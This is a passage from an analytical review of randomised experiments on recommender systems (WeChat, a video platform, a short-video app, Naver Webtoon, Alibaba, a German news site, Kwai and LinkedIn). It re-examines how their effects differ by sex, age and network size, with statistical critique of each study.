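A is 1 in the algorithm group and 0 in the no-cue group, and N is 1 for a non-redundant article, meaning one on a new topic. The controls include the user's sex, age and number of contacts, and the article's position and popularity. In the no-cue group, a new topic multiplied the odds of a click by e^β₂ = e^(−0.689) = 0.50. The estimate of γ was 0.093, so the multiplier in the algorithm group was e^(−0.689 + 0.093) = 0.55. People still preferred familiar topics, but slightly less. Adding cues to friends'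 articles had a smaller effect (γ = 0.035).

The two feeds contained different unfamiliar articles, so the algorithm's γ may reflect how well it found ones that a given person would open, rather than a change in the reader. The cue and no-cue groups both saw friends' articles, so γ for the cue measures how readers responded to the friends' names.

On another platform, by contrast, the social source broadened people's interests. HKUST (2024) describes how the platform in 2012 replaced an algorithm based on content with one based on the activity of a user's followers and the people the user followed. Users' interests then became less concentrated on particular topics. But this compares two algorithms, and the older one may have kept people closer to their existing interests than WeChat's algorithm, which deliberately mixes in some exploration.

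### Differences by sex, age and number of contacts

Huang and colleagues report that the algorithm made the articles people clicked on more novel in every group. The effect was larger for men, people aged 30 to 59 and people with many contacts, while cues had a larger effect on women, older people and people with few contacts. The paper shows these effects in a chart but reports no test of the differences between groups.

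An appendix gives exact figures for a related outcome, γ, which the researchers estimated separately for each group. It measures how much the algorithm or the cues raised users' willingness to click on a non-redundant article once it was on the screen. Standard errors are in parentheses:

| Group | Algorithm | Cues |
|---|---|---|
| Women | 0.112 (0.013) | 0.039 (0.013) |
| Men | 0.079 (0.009) | 0.028 (0.010) |
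| Under 30 | 0.084 (0.025) | 0.001 (0.024) |
| 30–59 | 0.097 (0.009) | 0.030 (0.009) |
| 60 and over | 0.059 (0.016) | 0.056 (0.020) |
| Few contacts | 0.057 (0.009) | 0.040 (0.012) |
| Many contacts | 0.210 (0.014) | 0.033 (0.011) |

On this outcome the algorithm had a larger effect on women than on men, the reverse of the result for clicked articles. Both can be true, because the novelty of what people click on also depends on what they see, and the algorithm showed women less novel articles. An invented example shows how this can reverse the order. Everyone clicks on 10% of the familiar articles they see, and the other figures are as follows:

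| | Women, friends' feed | Women, algorithm | Men, friends' feed | Men, algorithm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New topics among articles shown | 50% | 46% | 50% | 50% |
| Click rate on new topics | 5% | 6% | 5% | 5.5% |
| New topics among articles clicked | 33.3% | 33.8% | 33.3% | 35.5% |

The algorithm raises women's click rate on new topics twice as much as men's. But it also shows women fewer new topics, which cancels most of the gain. As a result, the novelty of clicked articles rises by 0.5 points for women and 2.2 points for men.

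The evidence that willingness rose more among women is weak. The estimates are 0.112 for women and 0.079 for men, a gap of 0.033 with a standard error of √(0.013² + 0.009²) = 0.016, so z is about 2.1 and p is 0.037. That would be significant at the 5% level if it were the only test, but the researchers compared groups on three traits for both the algorithm and the cues, at least six comparisons in all. The gap is not significant under a Bonferroni correction for six tests, which requires p below 0.05/6 = 0.008, or under the more lenient Benjamini–Hochberg procedure at a 5% false discovery rate. When novelty is measured by marginal diversity, the estimate is again larger for women (0.351 against 0.253), but z is only 1.8.

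The traits reported also changed between versions. Huang and Ji (2024) presented an earlier version, *Algorithmic vs. Friend-based Recommendations in Shaping Novel Content Engagement*, at a computer science conference. Its abstract, which Ji posted under *Research Projects*, mentions differences by gender, age and city tier (a ranking of Chinese cities). The 2025 paper drops city tier as a subgroup and reports on network size instead, so readers cannot be sure how many comparisons the researchers made.

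The differences in the effect of cues are weaker still. The difference between women and men has a z of 0.7, and the difference between people with few and many contacts has a z of 0.4. The age difference is the most suggestive, with a significant effect for people aged 60 and over and almost exactly zero effect for people under 30, but its z is only 1.8. Since cues can work only through willingness to click, these figures give little support to the claim that cues do more for women and for people with few contacts.

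The number of contacts may also be too crude a measure for studying how users respond to cues. *Understanding WeChat User Preferences and "Wow" Diffusion* examined how a user's active friends were connected to one another. When these friends formed more separate circles, users were more likely to click but less likely to tap "wow". Two people with 200 contacts each could therefore respond differently to the same label if their friends are connected differently.

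### Which column is which

The algorithm's effect was 0.057 in one network-size group and 0.210 in the other, a difference of more than nine standard errors, which is far too large to be chance. But the original table has only one label, "High", for its two network-size columns, so it is unclear which effect belongs to which group.

The table above gives the more likely reading, that the algorithm has a smaller effect on people with few contacts. The matching table for cues lists this group first, and the smaller effect is theirs if the order is the same here. This agrees with the main text, which reports that the algorithm increases the novelty of clicked articles more among people with many contacts.

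But the appendix also says that the algorithm's advantage over cues was especially clear for people with few contacts. On the reading above, the algorithm's advantage for this group was only 0.057 − 0.040 = 0.017, compared with 0.177 for people with many contacts. The appendix's claim would be correct only if the columns were swapped.

The article view counts, in which each view is one article appearing on one user's screen, help to decide between the two readings. If the columns were reversed, friends would have supplied about 18% of the friend feeds of people with few contacts and 9% for people with many. That is hard to believe, so the sentence in the appendix is probably a mistake. Outsiders cannot check because a non-disclosure agreement restricts access to the data. Lin works for WeChat's business group, and Huang is a consultant to Tencent, WeChat's owner, according to HKU Business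 School's *Shan Huang* page.

### How much of the feed came from friends

WeChat topped up the friend feeds with articles chosen by the algorithm, and these made up most of what people in the cue and no-cue groups saw. The two groups had 65.4 million article views between them, while the regression on cues, which covers only articles from friends, has 7.5 million. Friends therefore supplied about 11.5% of the views. The experiment effectively compared a feed chosen entirely by the algorithm with one that was almost nine-tenths algorithmic.

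The dilution was worse for some users. Suppose two people each see 30 articles. The first has few contacts, who shared two of the articles, and the second has many contacts, who shared eight. Switching to the algorithm replaces two articles for the first person and eight for the second, so the second person's reading can change more even if both respond to algorithms and friends in the same way.

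The published counts make it possible to estimate the friends' share for each group. The paper breaks down total views by trait only for the algorithm and no-cue groups together. Because WeChat assigned users by chance, these totals should be close to those for the two friend groups. The last column of this table divides the algorithm's effect on willingness by the share of the feed that friends supplied:

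| Group | Share of friend feeds from friends | Algorithm's effect | Effect ÷ share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Few contacts | 6.5% | 0.057 | 0.9 |
| Many contacts | 26% | 0.210 | 0.8 |
| Women | 11.5% | 0.112 | 1.0 |
| Men | 11.5% | 0.079 | 0.7 |
| Under 30 | 16% | 0.084 | 0.5 |
| 30–59 | 12% | 0.097 | 0.8 |
| 60 and over | 8% | 0.059 | 0.7 |

The algorithm's effect was nearly four times as large for people with many contacts as for people with few, but friends also supplied four times as much of the first group's feed. The effect is about the same in both groups when divided by friends' share of the feed. The biggest subgroup difference in the experiment could therefore come entirely from how much of the feed friends supplied, with no difference in how the two groups respond.

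Dilution would also explain why, in the paper, the algorithm reduced the novelty of articles less for people with few contacts than for people with many. If it replaced only 6.5% of the feed of people with few contacts, it could not have reduced the novelty of that feed by much.

People aged 60 and over got a smaller share from friends, which accounts for much of the gap between them and the middle-aged. Friends supplied the same share for women and men, so that share cannot explain the gap between the sexes.

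This calculation is rough because effects on log odds do not grow in exact proportion to the share of articles replaced. The figures in the last column would overstate the effect of replacing a feed made up entirely of friends' articles, so they are useful only for comparing groups. A more direct comparison gives a smaller effect. Among friends' articles alone, β₂ was −0.888 in the no-cue group, and the matching figure in the algorithm group was −0.589. The gap of 0.30 is about three times the reported effect of 0.093, but the experiment did not randomly assign who received friends' articles, so some of the gap may reflect differences between users.

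### Lower bounds and a check

Huang and colleagues treat their estimates as lower bounds, because a feed made up only of friends' articles would differ more from the algorithm's. They also kept friends' articles out of the algorithm's pool, which may have made the algorithm slightly worse than usual.

This is a good answer for the average effect. It also supports their claim that the algorithm mattered more than cues. They measured the effect of cues only on friends' articles, where it is strongest, and the diluted effect of the algorithm was still larger.

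It does not help to compare the groups. With lower bounds of 0.057 and 0.210, the true effect could be 0.8 for both groups, or could even be larger for people with few contacts than for people with many. To rank the groups, a reader needs to know how far each estimate lies below the true effect.

The researchers repeated their analysis on users who were likely to receive articles from friends. They trained a model to predict this from users' traits and the number of friends' articles they had received in the previous month. The model was right for 82.3% of the users held back for testing. The researchers applied it to all three groups and found similar average results.

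The researchers were right to use predicted receipt of friends' articles. Nobody in the algorithm group received these articles during the experiment, so the researchers could not have selected on actual receipt in the same way for every group. The model used only information from before the experiment, which keeps the groups comparable.

But this check removes only people who receive no articles from friends, so a user who receives two from friends and 28 from the algorithm stays in the analysis. The researchers also report the check only for the average effects. A better test would compare people with few and many contacts whose friends had supplied the same share of the feed in the month before the experiment.

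The diluted estimates correctly predict what would happen if WeChat stopped showing friends' articles in Top Stories, because people with few contacts would see little change. But the estimates cannot show whether people with many contacts gain more from algorithms than from friends in general, or how another platform's users would respond.

### Clicks, sharing and coming back

*AI versus Friends in Recommending Online Content* (2023) reports other outcomes from the same experiment, which covered more than 6.8 million articles and other items. Users clicked on more of what they saw and spent longer reading when the recommendations came from the algorithm, but they shared more and were more likely to keep using the platform when the recommendations came from friends.

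The study attributes the differences in clicks, reading time and sharing mainly to the articles. Friends' names contributed to the friend feed's higher retention. A platform that judged the feeds by a week's clicks would choose the algorithm, while one that cared most about retention might choose the friend feed.

The study describes the friend groups as seeing mainly friends' articles, which does not fit the 11.5% calculated above. Given that figure, it is surprising that changing such a small part of the feed affected whether people came back.

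The paper reports that the gap between the algorithm and friends varied with how active users were, how many names were displayed, and homophily, the tendency of people to resemble their friends. Activity has the same complication as network size. Someone who reads a lot will use up friends' articles sooner, so unless their friends also share more, more of their "friends' feed" will come from the algorithm.

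The algorithm's higher click rate may have affected the novelty results if the extra clicks came mostly from light users, for whom nearly every topic counts as new. Suppose 20% of heavy users' clicks and 80% of light users' clicks are on new topics. If light users go from 10% to 15% of all clicks, the overall share on new topics rises from 26% to 29%, although neither group has changed what it reads. This hypothetical rise is about as large as the 2.82 points in the experiment. The same effect could create a difference between women and men if one sex included more light users. Comparing people with similar click histories would show how large the effect is.

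### Is more novelty a benefit?

Huang and colleagues argue that engaging with novel content encourages creativity, reduces inequality in information and helps people take part in civic life. The experiment did not measure creativity, knowledge or civic participation, so these benefits are assumptions. They also present their results as evidence against the idea that algorithms trap people in "filter bubbles", where they see only what they already like.

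Topic labels are a crude guide to whether an article broadens someone's horizons. Judged by topic alone, celebrity gossip is non-redundant for a person who reads only about science, while a conservative article is redundant for a person who reads only left-wing commentary on the same topic. The results are therefore little help in judging whether algorithms isolate people from opposing political views, which is what many critics of filter bubbles worry about.

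The answer isn't clear from users' behaviour either. They were much less likely to click on unfamiliar topics, which could mean that the topics were of little use to them or that they were missing something worthwhile. Asking people some days later whether they were glad to have read an article would be more informative than counting clicks.

The effect is also small. Before the experiment, people clicked on an average of 12.5 articles a month. At that rate, someone who gave an extra 2.82% of their clicks to new topics would read about one more article on a new topic every three months. The increase could be larger if the algorithm also led them to click more often.

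Someone who opens Top Stories to follow a single subject, such as a medical condition, may be worse off with a more varied feed. A larger effect on men or on people with many contacts therefore does not mean that the algorithm served them better.

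## Other randomised trials that report results by sex and age

The WeChat experiment compared the algorithm with a feed from friends. Four other randomised trials, on a video-streaming service, a short-video app, an online marketplace and a comics site, compared two or more versions of a recommender and reported effects by sex, age or both. A fifth trial compared an algorithm with human editors on a German news site, and the researchers looked at how typical each reader's tastes were.

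### A video ranking and its effect by age

Li and Tuzhilin (2026), in *When Does a Recommendation Spark Curiosity?*, tested a recommender that tries to pick videos a person will be curious about. They worked with one of Asia's largest video-streaming platforms, which has more than 500 million monthly users. Its existing software ranked videos by their predicted relevance to the viewer. The new version kept that score and added another for curiosity, which depends on three things:

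- how far the video is from what the viewer has watched before
- how much the viewer has watched that is close to this video, since people who know nothing about a subject don't notice what they are missing
- how large a distance the viewer has recently become used to.

The curiosity score is highest for programmes that differ moderately from what a person has already watched. For example, someone who has watched several documentaries about ancient Rome might get one about Carthage, rather than another about Rome or a programme about motor racing.

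The experiment ran for a month in 2021, with 516,201 users and 27 million recommendations, or about 52 per user. On average, the new version raised the click-through rate (the share of recommendations that users clicked) by 2.75 percentage points. The share of recommendations that led to a finished video rose by 1.97 points, and viewing time rose by 0.71 minutes per recommendation.

The next table gives interaction estimates, each relative to a comparison group, with standard errors in parentheses. Estimates for clicks and finished videos are in percentage points.

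| Group | Compared with | Clicks | Finished videos | Minutes watched |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Women | Men | −0.89 (0.6) | −0.91 (0.6) | −0.33 (0.59) |
| Under 30 | No stated age | +11.46 (0.2) | +11.49 (0.2) | +3.10 (0.21) |
| 30–60 | No stated age | +5.78 (0.2) | +4.73 (0.3) | +1.39 (0.30) |
| Over 60 | No stated age | −13.84 (0.3) | −13.32 (0.3) | −1.39 (0.33) |

None of the differences between women and men is statistically significant, but the 95% confidence interval for clicks is wide, from −2.1 to +0.3 points. A difference of −2.1 points would mean that, with equal numbers of women and men, women gained about 1.7 points and men 3.8.

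The age gap is far larger, with people under 30 gaining 25 points more than people over 60. Li and Tuzhilin expected younger viewers to gain more because earlier consumer research had found them more willing to explore. But they tested each trait in a separate regression, so the age gap may partly reflect other traits. iPhone and iPad users gained 7.6 points more than people on less common operating systems. Premium subscribers, people with long viewing histories and recently active users also gained more. If older viewers on this platform watched less often or used different devices, that would account for some of the age gap.

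### Did viewers over 60 lose?

The interaction estimates do not directly show whether any group was worse off. The effect on people over 60 was 13.84 points lower than the effect on people with no stated age, but people over 60 would still have gained if those with no stated age gained more than 13.84 points.

The average effect makes this very unlikely. Let g be the gain among people with no stated age, and s the share of all recommendations that went to people over 60. The effect on people over 60 is g − 13.84, so they broke even only if g was at least 13.84 points. People under 30 and people aged 30 to 60 gained even more than g. Everyone who was not over 60 would therefore have gained at least 13.84 points, and the average effect would have been at least

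(1 − s) × 13.84.

The actual average was 2.75, so 1 − s could be at most 2.75/13.84, or 0.20. People over 60 would have had to receive at least 80% of the recommendations.

People over 60 almost certainly received less than 80% of the recommendations. Three quarters of users were 50 or younger, so at most a quarter were over 60. To receive 80% of the recommendations, that quarter would have needed an average of 12 times as many per person as everyone else. If they received a quarter of the recommendations, g could be at most 2.75 + 0.25 × 13.84 = 6.2 points, and they lost at least 7.6 points. With a smaller share, their loss would have been larger.

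The conclusion is the same for the other outcomes. People over 60 would have needed to receive at least 85% of the recommendations to break even on finished videos, and at least 49% to break even on viewing time.

The calculation assumes that the four age groups cover all users, and that the average effect is the mean of the group effects weighted by recommendations. Random assignment makes the second assumption approximately true. The regressions also adjust for traits of users and videos, but the average effect on clicks stays between 2.70 and 2.77 points whichever adjustments the researchers make. The "over 60" group is based on stated age, so it may include younger people who entered a false year of birth.

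Li and Tuzhilin describe their standard errors as robust, which usually means that they allow for unequal variance, but do not say that they are clustered by user. With 52 recommendations per user, the true standard errors could be up to about 7.2 (√52) times as large. Even then, the estimate for people over 60 would be more than six standard errors from zero. The differences by subscription, viewing history and recent activity, all around one point, would no longer be significant.

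The standard errors may not be far off, though. If all 27 million records were independent, the standard error of the average effect on clicks would be at most 0.02 points, but the reported figure is 0.1, so the researchers may have allowed for some of the repetition without saying so.

The size of the age gap is harder to believe than its direction. A loss of 7.6 points is possible only if people over 60 had clicked on at least 7.6% of their recommendations under the old system. The viewing-time figures are even harder to believe, because people under 30 gained 3.1 minutes more per recommendation than people with no stated age, although the average video lasted about three minutes and users did not click on every recommendation. Perhaps the platform's logs also count what people watched after the recommended video.

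The company has since deployed the new version and still uses it. Li and Tuzhilin estimate that it could bring in an extra $101–108 million a year. They accept that it can backfire for viewers who prefer familiar content, and advise platforms to give curiosity less weight for those viewers.

### Reading and commenting by women and men

The video experiment found no clear difference by sex on any of its outcomes. On a short-video app, the answer depended on the outcome. Zhang, Goh and colleagues, in *The Effect of Gender-Aware Curation Algorithms on User Engagement*, studied how an Asian app with more than 300 million daily users ranks the comments under its videos. The existing algorithm used each comment's text, likes and replies, along with the user's past behaviour in comment sections. The new one also used the user's gender, but not the gender of the person who wrote the comment. (Whether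 platforms should use gender in this way is a separate question.)

The experiment ran from 30 October to 19 November 2023. The main results come from 31 October alone, when 383,135 participants opened the comments on at least one video. They produced 12.4 million records, one for each video whose comments a participant opened.

Using gender in the ranking algorithm raised the time people spent reading comments by 1.0%, with no significant difference between women and men. Most of the extra reading was of replies, even though the algorithm did not rank them. Views of replies rose by 2.3%, while views of top-level comments barely changed.

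The effects on writing comments had opposite signs:

| | Old ranking | Change | Relative change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Women, comments on 1,000 videos | 23 | +0.6 | +2.6% |
| Men, comments on 1,000 videos | 26 | −0.9 | −3.5% |

These effects cancelled out, so the average effect on commenting was close to zero and not significant.

The standard errors in this study appear to treat every record as independent, although the average user contributed 32. The reported error of the interaction estimate, 0.2 comments per 1,000 videos, is about what the formula 4σ/√N gives for 12.4 million separate people. The estimate is −1.5, so z is about 7.5. Allowing for repeated records would reduce z, but not below 1.96 unless the correlation between records from the same user exceeded about 0.4. The difference between women and men is therefore probably real, though less certain than reported.

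Zhang and colleagues also followed users for three weeks, recording whether each person commented at all on a given day. Women became 0.4% to 1.1% more likely to comment, and men 0.7% to 1.1% less likely. Both effects kept the same direction in all three weeks, so they are unlikely to be a brief reaction to something new. The relative effects are smaller than those on the first day, but they are for a different outcome.

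Women comment on fewer of the videos they watch than men do, so the researchers present the result as a gain in gender diversity. But women in the control group were slightly more likely than men to comment on a given day (28.0% against 26.7% in the first week). The new ranking therefore narrowed the gap between the sexes per video and widened it per day. Men commenting less accounted for 60% of the per-video narrowing.

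The app bases its gender labels partly on what people watch, so the labels the algorithm used already contained information about behaviour. The gain in reading time may therefore not come from gender alone.

### Testing the proposed motives

Zhang and colleagues argue that men comment to stand out, so a man who sees his opinion already on the screen has less reason to post it. They think women care more about belonging to a community, and that comments they agree with make them feel more comfortable joining in.

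Some of the evidence comes from comments by people in the control group, who saw the old ranking. Men's comments were about 5% longer and used a more varied vocabulary, which the researchers treat as a sign of wanting to say something distinctive. Women were more likely to tag friends, write positive comments and like what other people had written. These differences are consistent with the theory, but they do not show that the motives caused the response to the new ranking.

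The researchers also reasoned that men who want attention should respond more strongly when they have a larger audience. They report that commenting fell more among men with more followers. However, the follower count in their regression is that of the person who made the video, so the result may apply more to popular videos than to popular commenters.

Comparing results by subject makes better use of the experiment. In categories such as cosmetics and parenting, where women were more than 60% of both users and commenters, the new ranking raised women's commenting by only 0.4%, compared with 3.5% in other categories. Zhang and colleagues infer that women already felt at home in the first set of categories and had less to gain. Another explanation fits the result equally well and needs no assumption about belonging. A gender-neutral algorithm that learns mostly from women's behaviour will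 already favour comments that women like, so adding gender gives it little new information.

The comments people saw do not support the theory very well either. Under the new ranking, both sexes saw a slightly smaller share of comments written by women. They also saw more comments that divided the people who replied, and this increase was larger for men. It is hard to see how these changes would give women a stronger sense of community or men less to argue about.

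In June 2024, the researchers ran another experiment in which both groups' rankings used gender and one group's also used past behaviour. This time they found no effect on commenting for either sex. So better personalisation does not always affect women and men in opposite ways, but this experiment did not repeat the original comparison between rankings with and without gender.

### Comics readers by sex and age together

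The trials described so far give results for one trait at a time. *LLM-Derived Priors for Thompson Sampling in Cold-Start Comment Recommendation* (Lee and Kang, 2026) reports effects for combinations of sex and age. The experiment ran on Naver Webtoon, a South Korean comics platform that shows readers' comments to advertise its titles. Each of three versions went to about 595,000 users between 7 March and 3 April 2026.

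All three versions used a method called Thompson sampling, which balances showing popular comments against trying out new ones:

1. For each comment, the system keeps a probability distribution over its possible click rates. It does this separately for eight groups of users, made up of two sexes and four age bands.
2. When a user arrives, the system draws one click rate at random from each comment's distribution for that user's group.
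3. It shows the ten comments with the highest draws.
4. Every hour, it updates the distributions with the latest clicks. A comment with little data has a wide distribution and will sometimes get a high draw, which gives it a chance to be seen.

The versions differed only in what they assumed about a comment's click rate before anyone had seen the comment. The baseline treated every possible click rate as equally likely. The other two used a language model (GPT-4.1) to predict the click rate from the comment. The gender version adjusted the prediction for how much the comment was likely to appeal to women or to men. The content version instead gave a bonus to comments that conveyed what was distinctive about the comic.

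The prediction counted as much as 40 real showings. If the model predicted a click rate of 25%, the system started with 10 clicks in 40 showings, plus the one click and one non-click that it always adds. After 100 real showings with 5 clicks, its estimate would be (10 + 1 + 5)/(40 + 2 + 100) = 11%, compared with (1 + 5)/(2 + 100) = 6% for the baseline.

These are the average results. The last row multiplies the first two.

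| | Baseline | Gender version | Content version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comments shown that users clicked | 1.82% | 1.85% | 1.72% |
| Clicks that led to reading the comic | 41.1% | 41.6% | 41.7% |
| Reads per 10,000 comments shown | 74.8 | 76.8 | 71.5 |

The only statistically significant change in the first two rows is the content version's 5.7% relative fall in clicks. Lee and Kang suggest that its comments acted as a filter, so fewer people clicked but those who did were more interested in the comic. On these figures, though, the filter led to a net loss of readers.

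The averages combine groups with very different results. The gender version's gains were concentrated among male users, and it raised clicks by 13.8% among boys aged 17 and under (95% interval 7.2% to 20.6%). In the four female groups, the estimates ranged from −5.2% to +0.8% and none was significant, so the negative estimates are not good evidence that the gender version harmed female users.

There is better evidence that women responded badly to the content version. Women aged 18 to 37 clicked 5.6% to 9.3% less often. Among women aged 28 to 37, however, the share of clicks that led to reading rose by 6.4%. Together, these two effects changed the number of reads per comment shown by between −3.5% and +0.5% for this group.

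Eight groups, two new versions and two outcomes give 32 comparisons, so one or two should be significant by chance. The increases in boys' clicks under the gender version and in reading among women aged 28 to 37 both have p-values below 0.001, low enough to pass a Bonferroni correction, but some of the other results may not pass. Unlike the previous two studies, this one clearly accounts for repeated records, because the researchers calculated uncertainty by resampling whole users.

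The baseline already learned separately for each sex and age band, so the trial shows how people responded to the language model's predictions, not whether using sex and age improves recommendations.

### Shopping without personal data

*The Value of Personal Data in Internet Commerce* (Sun, Yuan and colleagues, 2024) reports an experiment that removed personal data from a recommender to simulate a strict privacy law. It involved 555,800 customers of Alibaba, the largest online marketplace in China. The control group had the usual home page, with recommendations based on each customer's demographics, browsing and purchases. For the other group, Alibaba chose the products without using personal data.

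Without personal data, the system recommended much the same products to everyone. The number of different products it recommended fell from 4 million to about 280,000, according to CKGSB (2024), the Beijing business school where Sun works, and the top 1,000 products filled 90% of the recommendation slots. The click-through rate fell by 75.3%, page views by 33.6% and the value of sales by 81.1%.

According to a summary of the study by the University of Southern California's business school (USC Marshall, 2023), browsing and purchases fell most among women, newer customers and people from smaller cities and towns. The summary gives no figures, so readers cannot tell whether the drop was slightly or much larger for women than for men.

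It is also unclear whether women's larger loss was relative or absolute. If women use the home page more than men, a larger absolute loss would not mean that the algorithm had predicted their preferences better than men's.

Alibaba's baseline is also much weaker than those in the other trials. The video platform compared two personalised rankings, so its age gap is a difference in the effect of one additional feature. Alibaba's result reflects the effect of nearly all the customer data its home page used. Women may depend more than men on personalised shopping recommendations but benefit no more than men from a small improvement to them.

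### Typical and unusual tastes

When a shop recommends the same products to everyone, customers with unusual tastes are likely to lose the most. *The Editor and the Algorithm* (Claussen, Peukert and Sen, 2021) measures how an algorithm's effect depends on how typical a person's tastes are.

Their experiment on the home page of a major German news site lasted more than 20 weeks and involved millions of readers. On each visit, the site randomly showed the articles either in the editors' order or in an order partly chosen by an algorithm. The editors always chose the top three articles. The algorithm could pick the fourth, based on what was popular at the time and what the reader had clicked on before. Because the site randomised visits rather than people, the same reader often saw both versions.

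The algorithm raised clicks on the fourth position by about 4% on average, and by 18.5% for readers with about 50 visits. It did worse than the editors for readers it had little data on, and on days with surprising news, when past clicks poorly predicted what people wanted to read.

To measure typicality, Claussen and colleagues recorded how each reader's clicks were spread across news categories in the month before the experiment. They then compared each reader with all the others using cosine distance:

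distance = 1 − (a · b) / (|a| |b|)

Here a and b list two readers' clicks by category. The distance is 0 if both readers divide their clicks in the same proportions and 1 if they have no categories in common. Suppose one reader's clicks are 50% politics, 30% sport and 20% culture. The distance is only 0.02 to someone with 60%, 30% and 10%, but 0.62 to someone with 0%, 10% and 90%. A reader with a low average distance to everyone else has typical tastes.

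The algorithm increased clicks most for readers with typical tastes. For them, it matched the editors even without personal data, because they tended to like what was popular with other people. Readers with unusual tastes benefited more from each extra piece of personal data but started from a lower level. On days with more visitors, the algorithm had more clicks to learn from, but this helped only readers with typical tastes.

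An algorithm that relies heavily on other users' behaviour could produce differences by sex or age even if it never used either trait. On a platform where most users are young, older people's tastes will tend to be further from the average, so they would gain less from such an algorithm, and recruiting more young users would not help them. The same would apply to women on a platform with mostly male users. The disadvantaged group could therefore change from one platform to another, depending on each group's share of users and how much its tastes differ from everyone else's.

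This may be part of the reason the video ranking worked so badly for people over 60, who were at most a quarter of its users. But the ranking it replaced also learned from other people's behaviour, so how typical older viewers' tastes were can explain their loss only if typicality mattered more to the new ranking than to the old one. The platform could test this fairly easily by comparing older and younger viewers whose tastes were equally typical before the experiment.

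### Patterns across the trials

| Change tested | Users | Average effect | Effects by sex | Effects by age or other trait |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Video ranking: added a curiosity score | 516,201 | Clicks +2.75 points | No significant difference | Largest gain under 30; very probably a loss over 60 |
| Comment ranking: added the user's gender | 383,135 | Reading time +1.0%; commenting unchanged | Reading time similar; commenting +2.6% for women, −3.5% for men | – |
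| Shopping home page: removed personal data | 555,800 | Clicks −75%; sales value −81% | Larger loss for women | Larger loss for newer customers and smaller cities |
| Comics comments: added predictions adjusted for gender | About 595,000 per version | Clicks +1.5%, not significant | Gains concentrated among male users | Largest gain for boys aged 17 and under |
| Comics comments: added predictions that favour distinctive content | About 595,000 per version | Clicks −5.7% | Fewer clicks from women aged 18–37 | More reading per click for women aged 28–37 and boys aged 17 and under |
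| News home page: algorithm in place of editors | Millions | Clicks +4% | – | Larger gain for readers with typical tastes |

Neither sex consistently gains more across these trials. Women lost more than men when Alibaba removed personal data, but male users gained most from the comics predictions adjusted for gender. The trials changed different things, so their results are compatible, but a platform cannot use another company's trial to predict which sex will benefit from its own redesign.

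In several trials, the difference between women and men depends on the outcome measured. The comment ranking affected women's and men's reading equally but changed their commenting in opposite directions. The comics predictions lowered some women's clicks but raised the share of those clicks that led to reading. On WeChat, the algorithm raised willingness to click on new topics more among women but raised the novelty of the articles clicked more among men.

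The results by age are more consistent. Younger people gained most from the video ranking, and boys gained most from the comics predictions adjusted for gender. On WeChat, the algorithm's effect on willingness to click was smallest for people aged 60 and over, though much of that gap could be because their friends supplied few articles. Only the video trial gives strong evidence that older people did worse than before, and the oldest group in the comics trial included people as young as 38. It is therefore too early to conclude that new recommenders generally disadvantage older users.

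Results by city size are also partly consistent across the two trials. Customers from smaller cities lost most when Alibaba removed personal data. In the video trial, people in the largest cities gained 9.2 points less than people with no city on record, who gained about as much as people in medium and small cities. The calculation used for people over 60 implies that residents of the largest cities also lost, unless they received at least 70% of the recommendations. People in smaller places may have fewer alternatives nearby and so rely more on what an app suggests, but neither trial tested this.

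A longer history on the platform had opposite effects in different trials. Viewers with longer histories gained more from the curiosity ranking, and the German algorithm beat the editors only once it had enough data on a reader. But at Alibaba, newer customers lost most when the home page stopped using personal data, even though the company knew least about them. This is probably because experienced shoppers can search for what they want or return to shops they know, while newcomers depend on the home page. The amount of data a platform has on someone affects how good its recommendations are, but how much that person loses without them also depends on whether they have other ways to find what they want.

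## Network size and position: friend suggestions, followers and visibility

Newcomers to a social network have few contacts, so most platforms suggest people for them to add. Each suggestion affects both the person who sees it, who may gain a contact, and the person suggested, who may gain a follower. Recommending a post likewise affects both its reader and its author. A recommender could therefore give people with few contacts good recommendations while rarely showing them or their posts to anyone else. In the WeChat experiment, the algorithm had a larger effect on people with many contacts, but the experiment measured only the effect on people who received recommendations.

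### Who gains from friend suggestions

*People You May Know* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2020) reports a large randomised experiment with friend suggestions on the Chinese video app Kwai. The suggestions helped users build larger networks with more two-way ties, and these effects accumulated over time. Users also posted, watched and interacted more. Their networks became more varied and denser, with more of a person's contacts knowing each other.

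A new contact makes a network denser only if they know enough of the people already in it. Someone with four contacts has six possible ties among them, and if two of these exist, the density is 33%. Adding a fifth contact who knows three of the four raises the density to 50% (5 of 10 possible ties), while adding one who knows only one of them lowers it to 30%. The increase on Kwai therefore suggests that the software often introduced people who had several contacts in common.

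Wang and colleagues used a causal forest and found larger effects for younger users, men, people in big cities and urban areas, and people just starting to build their networks. Beginners probably know many people on the app whom they have not yet added, which may explain their strong response. Many beginners are presumably young, so the age result may partly reflect how complete a person's network already was.

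The result for big cities is the opposite of the pattern at Alibaba and in the video trial, where people in smaller places had more to gain. A friend suggestion is useful only if the right people have joined the app, which may be more likely in a big city.

A field experiment in *Tendencies toward triadic closure* (2025) helps to explain why people accept such suggestions. The researchers followed social media users from their own account and randomised whether each user already had a tie to someone who followed that account. Users with such a tie were 35% more likely to follow back, which the researchers attribute to a small on-screen cue indicating a possible mutual follower. People with few contacts will see such cues less often, so beginners may get less help recognising people they know, even though they may have more of them left to add. Platforms can also display a shared home town,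 school or employer, which encouraged friendships in a field experiment on another social network, especially between people who were otherwise different.

### LinkedIn and job moves

More contacts are not necessarily more useful contacts. LinkedIn, the professional network, tested different versions of its People You May Know algorithm on more than 20 million members in 2015 and 2019. Some versions suggested more weak ties and others more strong ones. The strength of a tie between members i and j depended on their mutual connections:

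strength = M / (Dᵢ + Dⱼ − M − 2)

M is the number of connections that members i and j share, and Dᵢ and Dⱼ are their total numbers of connections. Researchers also measured strength by how often they exchanged messages.

The researchers counted a job move as made through a tie when a member joined a company where a contact had reported working at least a year earlier, and the two had been connected for at least a year. They used only the differences in new ties that the random assignment had caused, because people who are looking for work may add different contacts from people who are not, which would make a simple comparison misleading.

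In the simple comparison, strong ties seemed to lead to more job moves. In the experiment, however, the chance that a new contact would lead to a job rose with the number of mutual connections up to about ten, then fell. When tie strength was measured by messages, the weakest ties helped most. An algorithm that always suggests the person with the most mutual connections first could therefore produce many accepted invitations but be poor at helping people find work.

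The researchers compared industries but did not compare women with men or younger with older members. Weak ties led to more job applications in industries that rely heavily on software, while strong ties led to more in less digital industries. Members who saw the suggestions were slightly younger and more active in job hunting than members in general.

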